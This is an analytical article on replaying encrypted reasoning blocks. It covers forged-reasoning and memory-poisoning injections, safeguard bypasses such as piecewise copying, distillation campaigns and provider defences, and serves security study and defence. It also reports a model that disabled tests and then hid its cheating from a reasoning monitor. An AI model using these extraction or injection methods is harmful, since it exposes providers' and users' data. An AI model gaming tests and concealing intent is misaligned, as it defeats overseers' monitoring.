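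The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications worked 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. But when the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

To see how models represent such text internally, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of several open models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each token $t$ with activations $h_t$, it estimates

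$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the model is treating the token as its own reasoning. Forged reasoning scored 79 percent on average, even though it was inside a user's message, and the models' real reasoning scored 68 percent. Among the forgeries and their reworded versions, those with the lowest scores succeeded 9 percent of the time and those with the highest 90 percent.

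A model from the same provider wrote the replayed block, and the server delivers it as reasoning, so the block doesn't need to imitate anything. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by writing directly into the reasoning section of three open models. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence telling the model to leave out an obvious choice.

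| Model | Obvious choice included, no insertion | With an absurd reason to omit it | With a plausible reason to omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same sentence in different places. The model attributed the omission to the user when the sentence was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the sentence was in the reasoning section. This is good evidence that position matters as well as style. However, a model has little reason to resist leaving a name off a list, whereas developers train models to be suspicious of requests to send files to strangers.

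### How often inserted reasoning works

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) describe testing in November whether two large open models would carry out harmful actions. They asked an agent to summarise a business document in which they had hidden a malicious task. The task was either to give an outsider a connection to the agent's machine or to add a backdoor to shared code. They wrote each task both as an ordinary instruction and in the style of each model's reasoning, and ran each version 50 times. The table gives the success rates when reasoning markers surrounded the hidden text, first for the connection task and then for the backdoor task.

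| Style of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 0%, 2% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 16%, 0% |
| Ordinary instruction | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

These results include the comparison missing from the Tübingen tests, and the ordinary instruction never worked. But style may not explain the whole difference. Illendula and colleagues took the text from a model's reasoning about how to carry out the task, so it also contained a plan, which they acknowledge could have helped.

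A similar attack targets agents that save their reasoning and look it up in later tasks. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) added false records to an agent's memory saying that it had already completed a safety check. An agent handling medical records then skipped the check in all 50 trials. The attack worked in 52 percent of trials on a question-answering agent and 48 percent on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the medical agent was more vulnerable because it faced a simple choice and saw nothing that contradicted the false record. The other two agents could see search results or product listings. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o mini.

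Some models can sometimes tell that a passage isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text arguing against a model's usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it would choose independent or blockbuster games. When asked whether someone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 reported it in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was, with no false alarms. When its reasoning had been altered, it moved away from the view the text argued for in 48.6 percent of cases, often without recognising that the text was foreign.

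Wang and colleagues' results may overstate a model's resistance to a replayed block, because they couldn't write into Claude's real reasoning section and instead put imitation reasoning at the start of its visible reply. They also found that models were better at detecting inserted reasoning when its style didn't match their own, and better at resisting it when it conflicted with their preferences. A block from a related model might be closer in style, and an instruction to make a backup doesn't conflict with any obvious preference.

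The rates in these studies range from zero to 100 percent, depending on the model, the task and the position of the text. The studies make the Tübingen results more believable, but none of them replayed encrypted blocks, so they can't supply the missing success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7.

### Harmful detail behind a harmless answer

Panfilov and colleagues also used replay to recover harmful information that a model had left out of its answer. They asked Opus 4.8 a question about a type of theft, rephrased from one in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. The visible answer contained only advice on prevention, but when Haiku 4.5 copied out the reasoning, the text included details of how thieves carry out the crime.

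The paper's abstract describes such cases as ones in which the model's answer safely rejects a malicious request. In the printed example, however, Opus 4.8 did not refuse. The request asked the model to consider the harmful part privately and leave it out of the answer, and the model complied. The weaknesses the thieves exploited were already notorious, so this example probably gave an attacker little new help. It shows that filtering the answer doesn't control what the reasoning contains, but it is one example, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

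Open models provide clearer cases. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, Qwen3-8B sets out detailed strategies for a harmful request in its reasoning, then refuses the request. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites research finding that models' reasoning is safe less often than their final answers. In a separate test, Illendula and colleagues tried to make three open models reveal customer records that the models had been told to protect. Of the 629 runs that leaked data, about a fifth leaked it only in the reasoning.

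### Why developers don't train the reasoning to be harmless

Developers could penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning contains harmful detail. This might well reduce the leak, because the danger is the text itself. However, such training makes reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, a drawback OpenAI cited when it announced o1.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment on this problem, in which the company trained a model on programming tasks that required it to make a set of tests pass. The model sometimes cheated by disabling the tests. A second model, acting as a monitor, read the first model's reasoning and usually caught the cheating, because the plan was written there openly. The researchers then lowered the first model's reward whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It cheated less often,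 but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the content of reasoning. It repeated this position in April 2026 in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, where Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company already monitors its internal agents' reasoning for misbehaviour.

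The policy isn't always easy to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that while it was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning to the system that calculates rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

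Panfilov and colleagues see a benefit in encrypting reasoning, because it lets a model consider harmful information without disclosing it. But they note that encryption also keeps users from finding a planted instruction in a block they are about to send.

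## Evidence that replay was used to copy models

Providers say they encrypt reasoning mainly to stop distillation, so for them the worst use of replay would be to collect training data for a rival model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had tried in July to extract its models' reasoning on a large scale. It linked part of the activity to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The Tübingen team found that one of those models, Kimi-K3, responds unusually strongly to reasoning recovered from Claude. Neither finding shows that reasoning obtained by replay was used to train a finished model.

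### What reasoning adds to an answer

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the replies, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce the same text. For a question $x$ and a saved reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to each token that the strong model wrote. Every token in the reply therefore corrects the student a little.

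The Tübingen team asked about the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. If the saved reply is just "5003", the student learns that this number goes with this question, but not how to find it. If the reply includes the reasoning, the student also learns which divisors to try and how to check the result, methods it can use on other numbers. Panfilov and colleagues call reasoning a "far denser supervision signal" for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, lists distillation from reasoning among the most urgent kinds.

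To show how much reasoning is worth, the Tübingen team cites an experiment that used no hidden reasoning at all. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, reconstructed plausible reasoning from what OpenAI shows its customers:

1. They collected 10,000 problems with full reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and had another model condense the reasoning into summaries that resembled OpenAI's.
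2. They trained an "inversion model" to work backwards from a problem, its summary and its answer to the full reasoning.
3. They sent 10,000 other problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173.28, and the inversion model wrote reasoning to fit each answer and summary.
4. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reconstructed reasoning together with GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

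The student then solved 76.0 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 68.4 percent for a student trained on the answers alone. These are the two figures the August paper quotes, but the comparison looks less impressive beside the other results. JEEBench, in the last column, covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
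|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training on answers alone lowered the student's MATH500 score by 2.8 points, so only 4.8 of the 7.6 points between the two quoted figures are improvement over the original student. A developer could also have trained on R1's reasoning, which anyone can read, without using OpenAI's models. The student trained on reconstructed reasoning solved 19 more of the 500 MATH500 problems than the one trained on R1's reasoning, but chance could explain much of that difference, and there was no difference on JEEBench.

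Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so the student had little to gain. A copier has more to gain when it is far behind the model it copies. When the researchers instead built the inversion model from a much weaker open model's reasoning, the student scored 31.6 percent on JEEBench, compared with 19.7 percent after training directly on the weak model's reasoning.

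### Whether a copier needs the exact text

Replay gives a copier the model's actual reasoning, or something close to it, instead of a reconstruction. To measure the difference, Zhang and colleagues treated R1 as if its reasoning were hidden, reconstructed it with the help of the weaker model, and trained students on each version. The Qwen student scored 43.7 percent on JEEBench when trained on the genuine reasoning, 36.3 percent when trained on the reconstruction, and 24.0 percent when trained on answers and summaries. On MATH500, the genuine reasoning beat the reconstruction by only 0.4 points. Genuine reasoning may work better partly because it includes dead ends, which the inversion model mostly leaves out because it starts from the answer.

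Later training may remove even this advantage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, by Panfilov and four co-authors, argues that a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. The student has to succeed occasionally for this to work, and even approximate reasoning from a stronger model can make success more likely. In the paper, data that is easy to get from current APIs improved students as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

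OpenAI reached a different result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that student models OpenAI trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when they learned from exact reasoning than from high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, but it gives no scores.

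Both results could be correct. A high-level summary contains less than a careful reconstruction, the tasks may have differed, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning was "lightweight", so more of it might have closed the gap. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stress the value of hidden reasoning. On the present evidence, exact reasoning helps a copier most on some kinds of task and when the copier can't do much further training. A copier without exact reasoning can still distil a model in other ways.

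### What decoding costs

Getting readable text out of encrypted blocks was cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate about $720 for 10,000 blocks decoded with Claude Haiku 4.5, allowing 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each. That makes

$$10{,}000 \times 12{,}000 = 120 \text{ million tokens}$$

in each direction. Haiku costs $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output, so the input comes to $120 and the output to $600, or 7.2 cents per block in all.

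The estimate is too high for much reasoning, which is shorter than 12,000 tokens, but it covers only the cost of decoding. The copier must also pay for the stronger model to write the reasoning, unless the blocks come from logs that other people have posted.

The estimate also assumes that each block needs only one attempt. This is reasonable for Claude, where one fixed request worked throughout the main test, but the team made as many as 50 copies of each GPT block. At Haiku's prices, 50 copies of 10,000 blocks would cost $36,000. OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning, has 1.2 million examples, and decoding that many blocks once each would cost about $86,400. A company that trains large models could easily afford either sum, but it would have more trouble sending so many requests without the provider noticing.

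### The campaign that OpenAI reported

OpenAI's September 30, 2026 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an effort that began in the first week of July to extract its models' reasoning. The company calls the activity only "consistent with" distillation, because it could see people requesting the reasoning but not what they did with it afterwards.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on July 1. The activity grew until July 24 and 25, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that matched an extraction pattern. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

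The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out as plain text. They did not break the encryption or get into OpenAI's databases. The Tübingen team was testing essentially the same method at about the same time. OpenAI called the method "novel", although Green had reported the replay step to the company in May.

CyberScoop does not report how many of the 16,000 prompts worked. Some probably did, because OpenAI writes that the operators manipulated its models so that reasoning "could be reproduced in forms visible to the requester". If every prompt had returned a complete text, the operators would have collected more examples in two days than Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment.

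The real number may have been far lower. To get past OpenAI's safeguards, the Tübingen team sometimes had to copy GPT reasoning in pieces of fewer than 50 tokens. A 4,000-token text would take more than 80 such pieces. If the operators faced the same obstacle and needed a separate prompt for each piece, 16,000 prompts would have recovered fewer than 200 complete texts. But they may have found a better technique, and the 16,000 prompts cover only two days of a four-week campaign.

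The number of users is also hard to interpret. On July 24 and 25, users sent an average of about four prompts each, which would have made any one account less conspicuous. But CyberScoop reports that OpenAI doesn't know whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users may include separate groups. A few of the earliest requests could have come from the Tübingen team, which tested OpenAI's models in early July, but a team of eight can't account for the thousands of users later in the month.

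Green's post had been online for a month when the campaign began, so the operators could have got the idea from him. They could also have found it themselves, since a developer on OpenAI's forum had already invited people to try another organization's blocks. No source shows which happened. The August paper came out almost two weeks after OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, so the paper can't have prompted it.

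### The attribution to Moonshot AI

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for this, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". It may well have a good reason to withhold the details, since explaining how it connects accounts to a company would help the next group avoid detection. But outsiders have to trust an attribution made by one of Moonshot's competitors.

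Anthropic was a little more open about its evidence in February, when it accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude, though readers can't check that evidence either. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Anthropic identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, with some confirmation from others in the industry. For DeepSeek, it also describes accounts with identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods.

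In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) also name Moonshot among six Chinese companies that they say have distilled American models. They list reasoning extraction as one of the more advanced tactics. This makes OpenAI's accusation more plausible, but the advisory's summary describes the companies' conduct only in general terms and does not connect Moonshot to the requests in July.

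The advisory also says that Chinese companies buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that hide where a request comes from. A provider that traces a suspicious request to such a proxy still has to find out which of the proxy's customers sent it.

CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply. The best-known denials are from July and concern a different accusation. On July 22, The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi-K3, using a special platform for large-scale distillation. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen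 (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, cited researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence, some of whom also highlighted the model's technical innovations.

Replay is unlikely to explain any copying of Fable 5, since no weaker Claude model could read that model's reasoning blocks in the Tübingen team's July tests.

### How Kimi-K3 responds to Claude's reasoning

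The Tübingen team looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. It already had reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8, and it could write directly into Kimi-K3's reasoning because that model is open.

Panfilov and colleagues chose 30 problems, half of them in STEM, from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. For each problem, they placed the first 1 percent of Opus's reasoning at the start of Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the entire visible answer on its own.

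In one example, the inserted text was a single sentence restating a physics problem about photons in a ring of cavities. Kimi-K3's answer then opened with the same heading as Opus's, "Setting Up the Problem", followed by two sentences almost identical to Opus's. The physics might explain why two models used the same terms, but not why they used the same heading. Without the inserted sentence, Kimi-K3 began differently and used no heading.

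To measure the effect, the team counted the words and two- and three-word sequences that Kimi-K3's answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's. It sampled answers in batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100, took the closest match from each batch, and averaged the results. It repeated the test with another open model, Inkling, and then tested Kimi-K3 and Inkling with opening reasoning from each other.

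| Model answering | Source of the inserted reasoning | Problems | Overlap without it | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
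| Inkling | Kimi-K3 | STEM | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Inkling | Kimi-K3 | other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

Opus's reasoning moved Kimi-K3's answers closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. Because making eight comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. Both of Kimi-K3's results with Opus are far below that threshold, with p-values of 0.00002 and 0.000006, and none of the other six results meets it. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and not every model's reasoning produces it in Kimi-K3.

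The table also shows that Kimi-K3 does not simply write like Opus. Its ordinary answers to the STEM problems overlapped more with Inkling's answers (0.337) than its answers after the insertion overlapped with Opus's (0.305). These scores aren't strictly comparable, because some reference answers use more common words than others. The unusual finding is how much Kimi-K3's answers changed when it was given a little of Opus's reasoning.

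Panfilov and colleagues also measured how well several open models predicted the recovered reasoning, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 predicted passages from Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. In a third test, which used classifiers trained to recognise a model's style, a short piece of Opus's reasoning made the reasoning of both Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Opus's. Sol's reasoning likewise shifted Kimi-K3 towards Sol. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change.

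### Why this does not establish distillation

The team titled this part of its paper "The Elephant in the Room" but says the analysis can't establish that anyone distilled anything. It cites a small sample, mostly of benchmark problems, which it could not expand because the providers had already blocked the method. The recovered reasoning may also differ from what Opus wrote, and the team did not fully control the settings of the services it used to run the open models.

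A more basic difficulty is that Kimi-K3 could have learned Claude's style without distillation from hidden reasoning. Claude's visible answers are all over the internet, and a developer may collect them deliberately or by accident. Earlier Claude models also showed customers more of their reasoning. A model trained on any of this text might recognise a typical Claude opening and continue in the same style. A stronger model may also predict other models' reasoning better because it is better at predicting text in general, which could explain some of the perplexity results.

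Kimi-K3's own style may contribute too. In the printed examples, it ordinarily reasons in clipped phrases that leave out many small words. An opening in complete sentences could lead it to write more fully, which would bring its answers closer to Opus's. The control with Inkling's reasoning counts against this explanation, but only if Inkling's openings are as fluent as Opus's.

The word-overlap test compares just two models, and neither is known to have trained on Opus's reasoning. A more informative experiment would train one copy of a model on recovered Opus reasoning and another on Opus's visible answers, then check whether the test can tell them apart. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the size of a shift where it came from. The absence of a shift is just as hard to interpret. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling reasoning, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't shift, perhaps because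 any distillation involved models other than Opus 4.8.

The dates also make it hard to connect Kimi-K3 with the campaign against OpenAI. Moonshot had evidently built the model by July 22, when Kratsios accused the company of copying Fable 5 to make it. The News International expected it to go public by July 27. The surge in extraction attempts came on July 24 and 25, too late to have contributed much to that version. Moonshot could have used reasoning collected in the first three weeks of July in a last stage of training, but OpenAI says that activity in that period started at a low level. In addition, the campaign targeted GPT models, whereas the clearest change in Kimi-K3's answers came from Claude's reasoning.

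## The repairs and what they leave exposed

When Green first described the problem in May, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he advised OpenAI and Anthropic to manage their keys better and to prevent anyone from replaying a block in another session or from another account. He called this the "easy stuff", in contrast to the leaks through length and timing, which no change to the encryption would fix. His advice didn't mention replay across models, which the Tübingen team later used to reach a weaker decoder.

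### How the published attacks stopped working

Before publishing their paper, Panfilov and colleagues sent their full method to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and by August the team could no longer reproduce the attacks. The providers must have made the repairs some time before the paper appeared on August 10, because the team compared Kimi-K3 with Claude after the repairs were in place.

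The paper credits the repairs to this disclosure, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI made its repair as part of its response to the July extraction campaign. OpenAI had both reasons to act at about the same time, so either could have prompted the repair.

A failed attack doesn't show what stopped it. The server might reject the block or silently drop it. Or it might still decrypt the block, but the model now refuses to copy the text or a filter catches the copy on its way out. In that case, a new jailbreak could again expose the encrypted text in logs that are already online.

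Writing for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues describe the repair as tighter validation, such as adding session information to a block so that it works only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. But they could not see the providers' servers, and Anthropic's documentation contradicts part of their description. According to Anthropic, in December Haiku 4.5 could still read blocks from Opus 4.8, the same pair the team had used to demonstrate the attack.

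Anthropic may therefore have protected its older models with filters that recognise attempts to copy out reasoning. It lists such filters among the defences it had before its latest changes. It may also check older blocks in a way it hasn't documented.

### What the providers report changing

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. It also banned the accounts involved, improved its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, and expanded its network monitoring. This description doesn't establish whether OpenAI now ties each block to an account, a conversation or both. OpenAI also said other companies' models have the same vulnerability, and shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum. In November, OpenAI described its defences against distillation as a combination of model training,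 safeguards, detection and enforcement, so it evidently doesn't rely on encryption alone.

For Google, the evidence of a repair comes from the Tübingen team, whose attack stopped working on Gemini models too.

Anthropic calls its new system "preserved thinking". In May, the company saw no security implications in replay. It now explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that precedes a reasoning block. It also acknowledges that blocks can contain private information that nobody can see when inspecting a log.

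The new system checks a block in up to three ways:

- **Conversation.** The server compares the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages with those that preceded the block when Claude wrote it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the server drop the affected blocks.
- **Model.** Each model reads blocks only from certain other models. If the customer switches to a model that can't read a block, the server drops the block for that request, and the block works again when the customer switches back.
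- **Account.** Some models' blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. The server drops them anywhere else.

The documented protection varies between models.

| Claude model | Checks the earlier conversation | Blocks it writes work only in the original or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | for all accounts | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | yes |
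| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | no |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | no | no |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. Someone with an older account can therefore still edit a conversation with Opus 5.5, and grey markets already sell access to accounts. But Haiku 4.5 and the other older models can't read Opus 5.5's blocks, so an attacker would have to get a newer model to reveal the reasoning.

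The account rule keeps strangers from decoding a shared or leaked log and makes it harder for distillers to move the blocks they have collected to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so companies that spread their work over several accounts should avoid the sort of failures that LiteLLM's users had with OpenAI.

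The rule would also confuse anyone who repeated Green's original test. Sending a Fable 5.2 block from an unrelated account produces no error, as was the case with Claude blocks in May, but the model no longer receives the block. To discover this, a tester would have to check a separate field of the reply, where the API lists the blocks it dropped.

### What the 90 to 99 percent figure measures

On October 12, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that it had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted.

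This figure covers reasoning that distillers obtained by any method, so it doesn't measure how often replay fails. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers had switched to a method that the company doesn't detect, the figure would look just as good.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes one defence, a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. It has caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 percent, or fewer than 1 in every 1,000 legitimate requests.

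Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue, since distillers are paying customers and the traffic it refused totaled trillions of tokens.

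With so many changes in the same few months, the total can't show how much the restrictions on reusing blocks achieved by themselves.

### The proposed chain of blocks

The Tübingen team also published its own design. The first step is to put the customer's account in the associated data of every block. This would stop Ben without requiring the provider to keep records of past requests, but Ann could still replay her own block in a new session.

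To make that harder, Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block to its session and to the block before it. Their formula uses one symbol for both the reasoning in a block and the value calculated from it. With separate symbols, it becomes

$$L_{n+1} = H\big(u \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(R_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1\big),$$

where:

- $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that changes completely if the input changes at all;
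- $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end;
- $u$ is the user's account and $s$ is the session;
- $R_n$ is the reasoning in block $n$;
- the two salts are extra values that make the result harder to guess;
- $L_{n+1}$ is the resulting link, which the provider puts in the associated data of block $n+1$.

Suppose the taxi task gives Ann three blocks in session 1. The first contains the model's decision to check the flight ($R_1$), the second its conclusion that the taxi should come at 10 ($R_2$), and the third its plan for finding a larger car ($R_3$). The first block has no predecessor, so let $R_0$ be a fixed starting value. The provider then calculates the links as follows:

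$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= H(\text{Ann} \,\|\, 1 \,\|\, H(R_0 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)\\
L_2 &= H(\text{Ann} \,\|\, 1 \,\|\, H(R_1 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)\\
L_3 &= H(\text{Ann} \,\|\, 1 \,\|\, H(R_2 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

When Ann's program sends the blocks back, the server identifies her account from the API key and decrypts block 1. It uses $R_1$ to calculate the link for block 2, decrypts block 2, and uses $R_2$ to do the same for block 3. If a link differs from the one the provider originally used, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

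| What the provider receives | What the server uses to check block 2 | Result for block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in Ann's session 1 | Ann, session 1, $R_1$ | passes |
| Block 2 alone in Ann's session 2 | Ann, session 2, $R_0$ | error |
| Block 2 alone, in a new request that Ann labels "session 1" | Ann, session 1, $R_0$ | error |
| Blocks 1 and 2 from Ben's account, labelled "session 1" | Ben, session 1, $R_1$ | error |
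| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in order from Ann, labelled "session 1", then a request to copy them out | Ann, session 1, $R_1$ | passes |

Ann can choose the session label because a stateless server keeps no list of sessions. The server identifies the account from the API key, which Ben would have to steal, but it has to take the session's name from the request. The link to the previous block is therefore the main protection against Ann.

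The team acknowledges that someone can still replay a whole conversation in order, as in the last row, but expects the chain to raise the cost substantially. This depends on the length of the conversation. Imagine a session with 50 blocks of 4,000 tokens each. To copy each block in a separate request, the attacker would have to send all the blocks before it as well, for a total of

$$4{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 5.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

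instead of 200,000. At Haiku 4.5's prices, the cost of recovering the session would rise from about $1.20 to $6.10, not counting the other messages.

A distiller can avoid even this by asking every question in a new session. Each conversation then has one question and one block, as in the team's factoring example, and block 1 passes whenever Ann sends it with the right label. The chain would do little to stop people from collecting reasoning this way.

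The formula also leaves out the user's messages, although the paper describes the chain as covering them. A provider that followed the formula literally would let Ann rewrite everything around the blocks. Elsewhere, the paper suggests also hashing the exact prompt and conversation history, which is closer to what Anthropic now checks.

### Effects on ordinary use

The strictest rules would interfere with things that customers legitimately do.

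A developer may want to branch a conversation by returning to an earlier point and trying something else. The chain supports this as long as both branches keep the original session's name. The branches share the same blocks up to the point where they split, and each then continues with its own links.

**Dropping old turns.** Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read, so programs remove or summarise the oldest parts. If Ann's program removes block 2, the server will check block 3 against $R_1$ instead of $R_2$ and reject it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose a weaker guarantee: the server checks that the remaining blocks are in the right order but allows some to be missing.

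They would implement this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the blocks in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. If the provider keeps the root, a customer can prove that a block belongs to the session by supplying a few of the other hashes, about ten in a session of 1,000 blocks. The provider has to store a root for every session, so the API is no longer completely stateless. But a root is only a short hash, and storing it is much easier to reconcile with a promise not to keep customers' data than storing the reasoning itself.

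Anthropic instead offers to summarise older turns on its own servers. It expects this to replace the summaries that customers' programs make, which it considers the most common reason customers will need to change their software. Customers who still edit the history themselves can have the affected blocks dropped, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes.

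**Changing models.** The chain doesn't include the name of the model, so customers can switch to a cheaper one and keep their reasoning. This also means a weaker model can still be used to decode the blocks. The team separately suggests that providers could reject any block from a different model, which would prevent this but also stop legitimate customers from keeping their reasoning when they switch. Anthropic's one-way restriction falls between the two, since a customer who moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses Fable's reasoning only until they move back.

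**Resending blocks.** The paper also lists non-replayability, a property under which the server never accepts the same block twice, even within one session. This would stop someone from replaying a whole conversation, but it would also break the taxi task, where Ann's program has to resend block 1 with each new request.

A provider could issue fresh copies of all the earlier blocks with every reply. But if Ann lost her connection before the reply arrived, her blocks would be unusable. Two branches of a conversation could also no longer share a history. The rule doesn't seem workable as written for a stateless service, which keeps no record of the blocks it has accepted.

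Providers can watch for suspicious reuse without banning all reuse. The team suggests flagging accounts that send the same block in many different sessions or cause many decryption errors, and revoking individual blocks if someone appears to be extracting them.

### Logs that are already public

A new format can't protect blocks that a provider already made in the old one. Anyone who downloaded Ann's log in June has blocks that aren't tied to her session or to the previous block.

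Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to retire the old keys. Every block made with a retired key, including copies that strangers have saved, would become permanently unreadable through the API. If the provider kept a retired key, someone who stole it could still decrypt the blocks, so destroying it would be safest.

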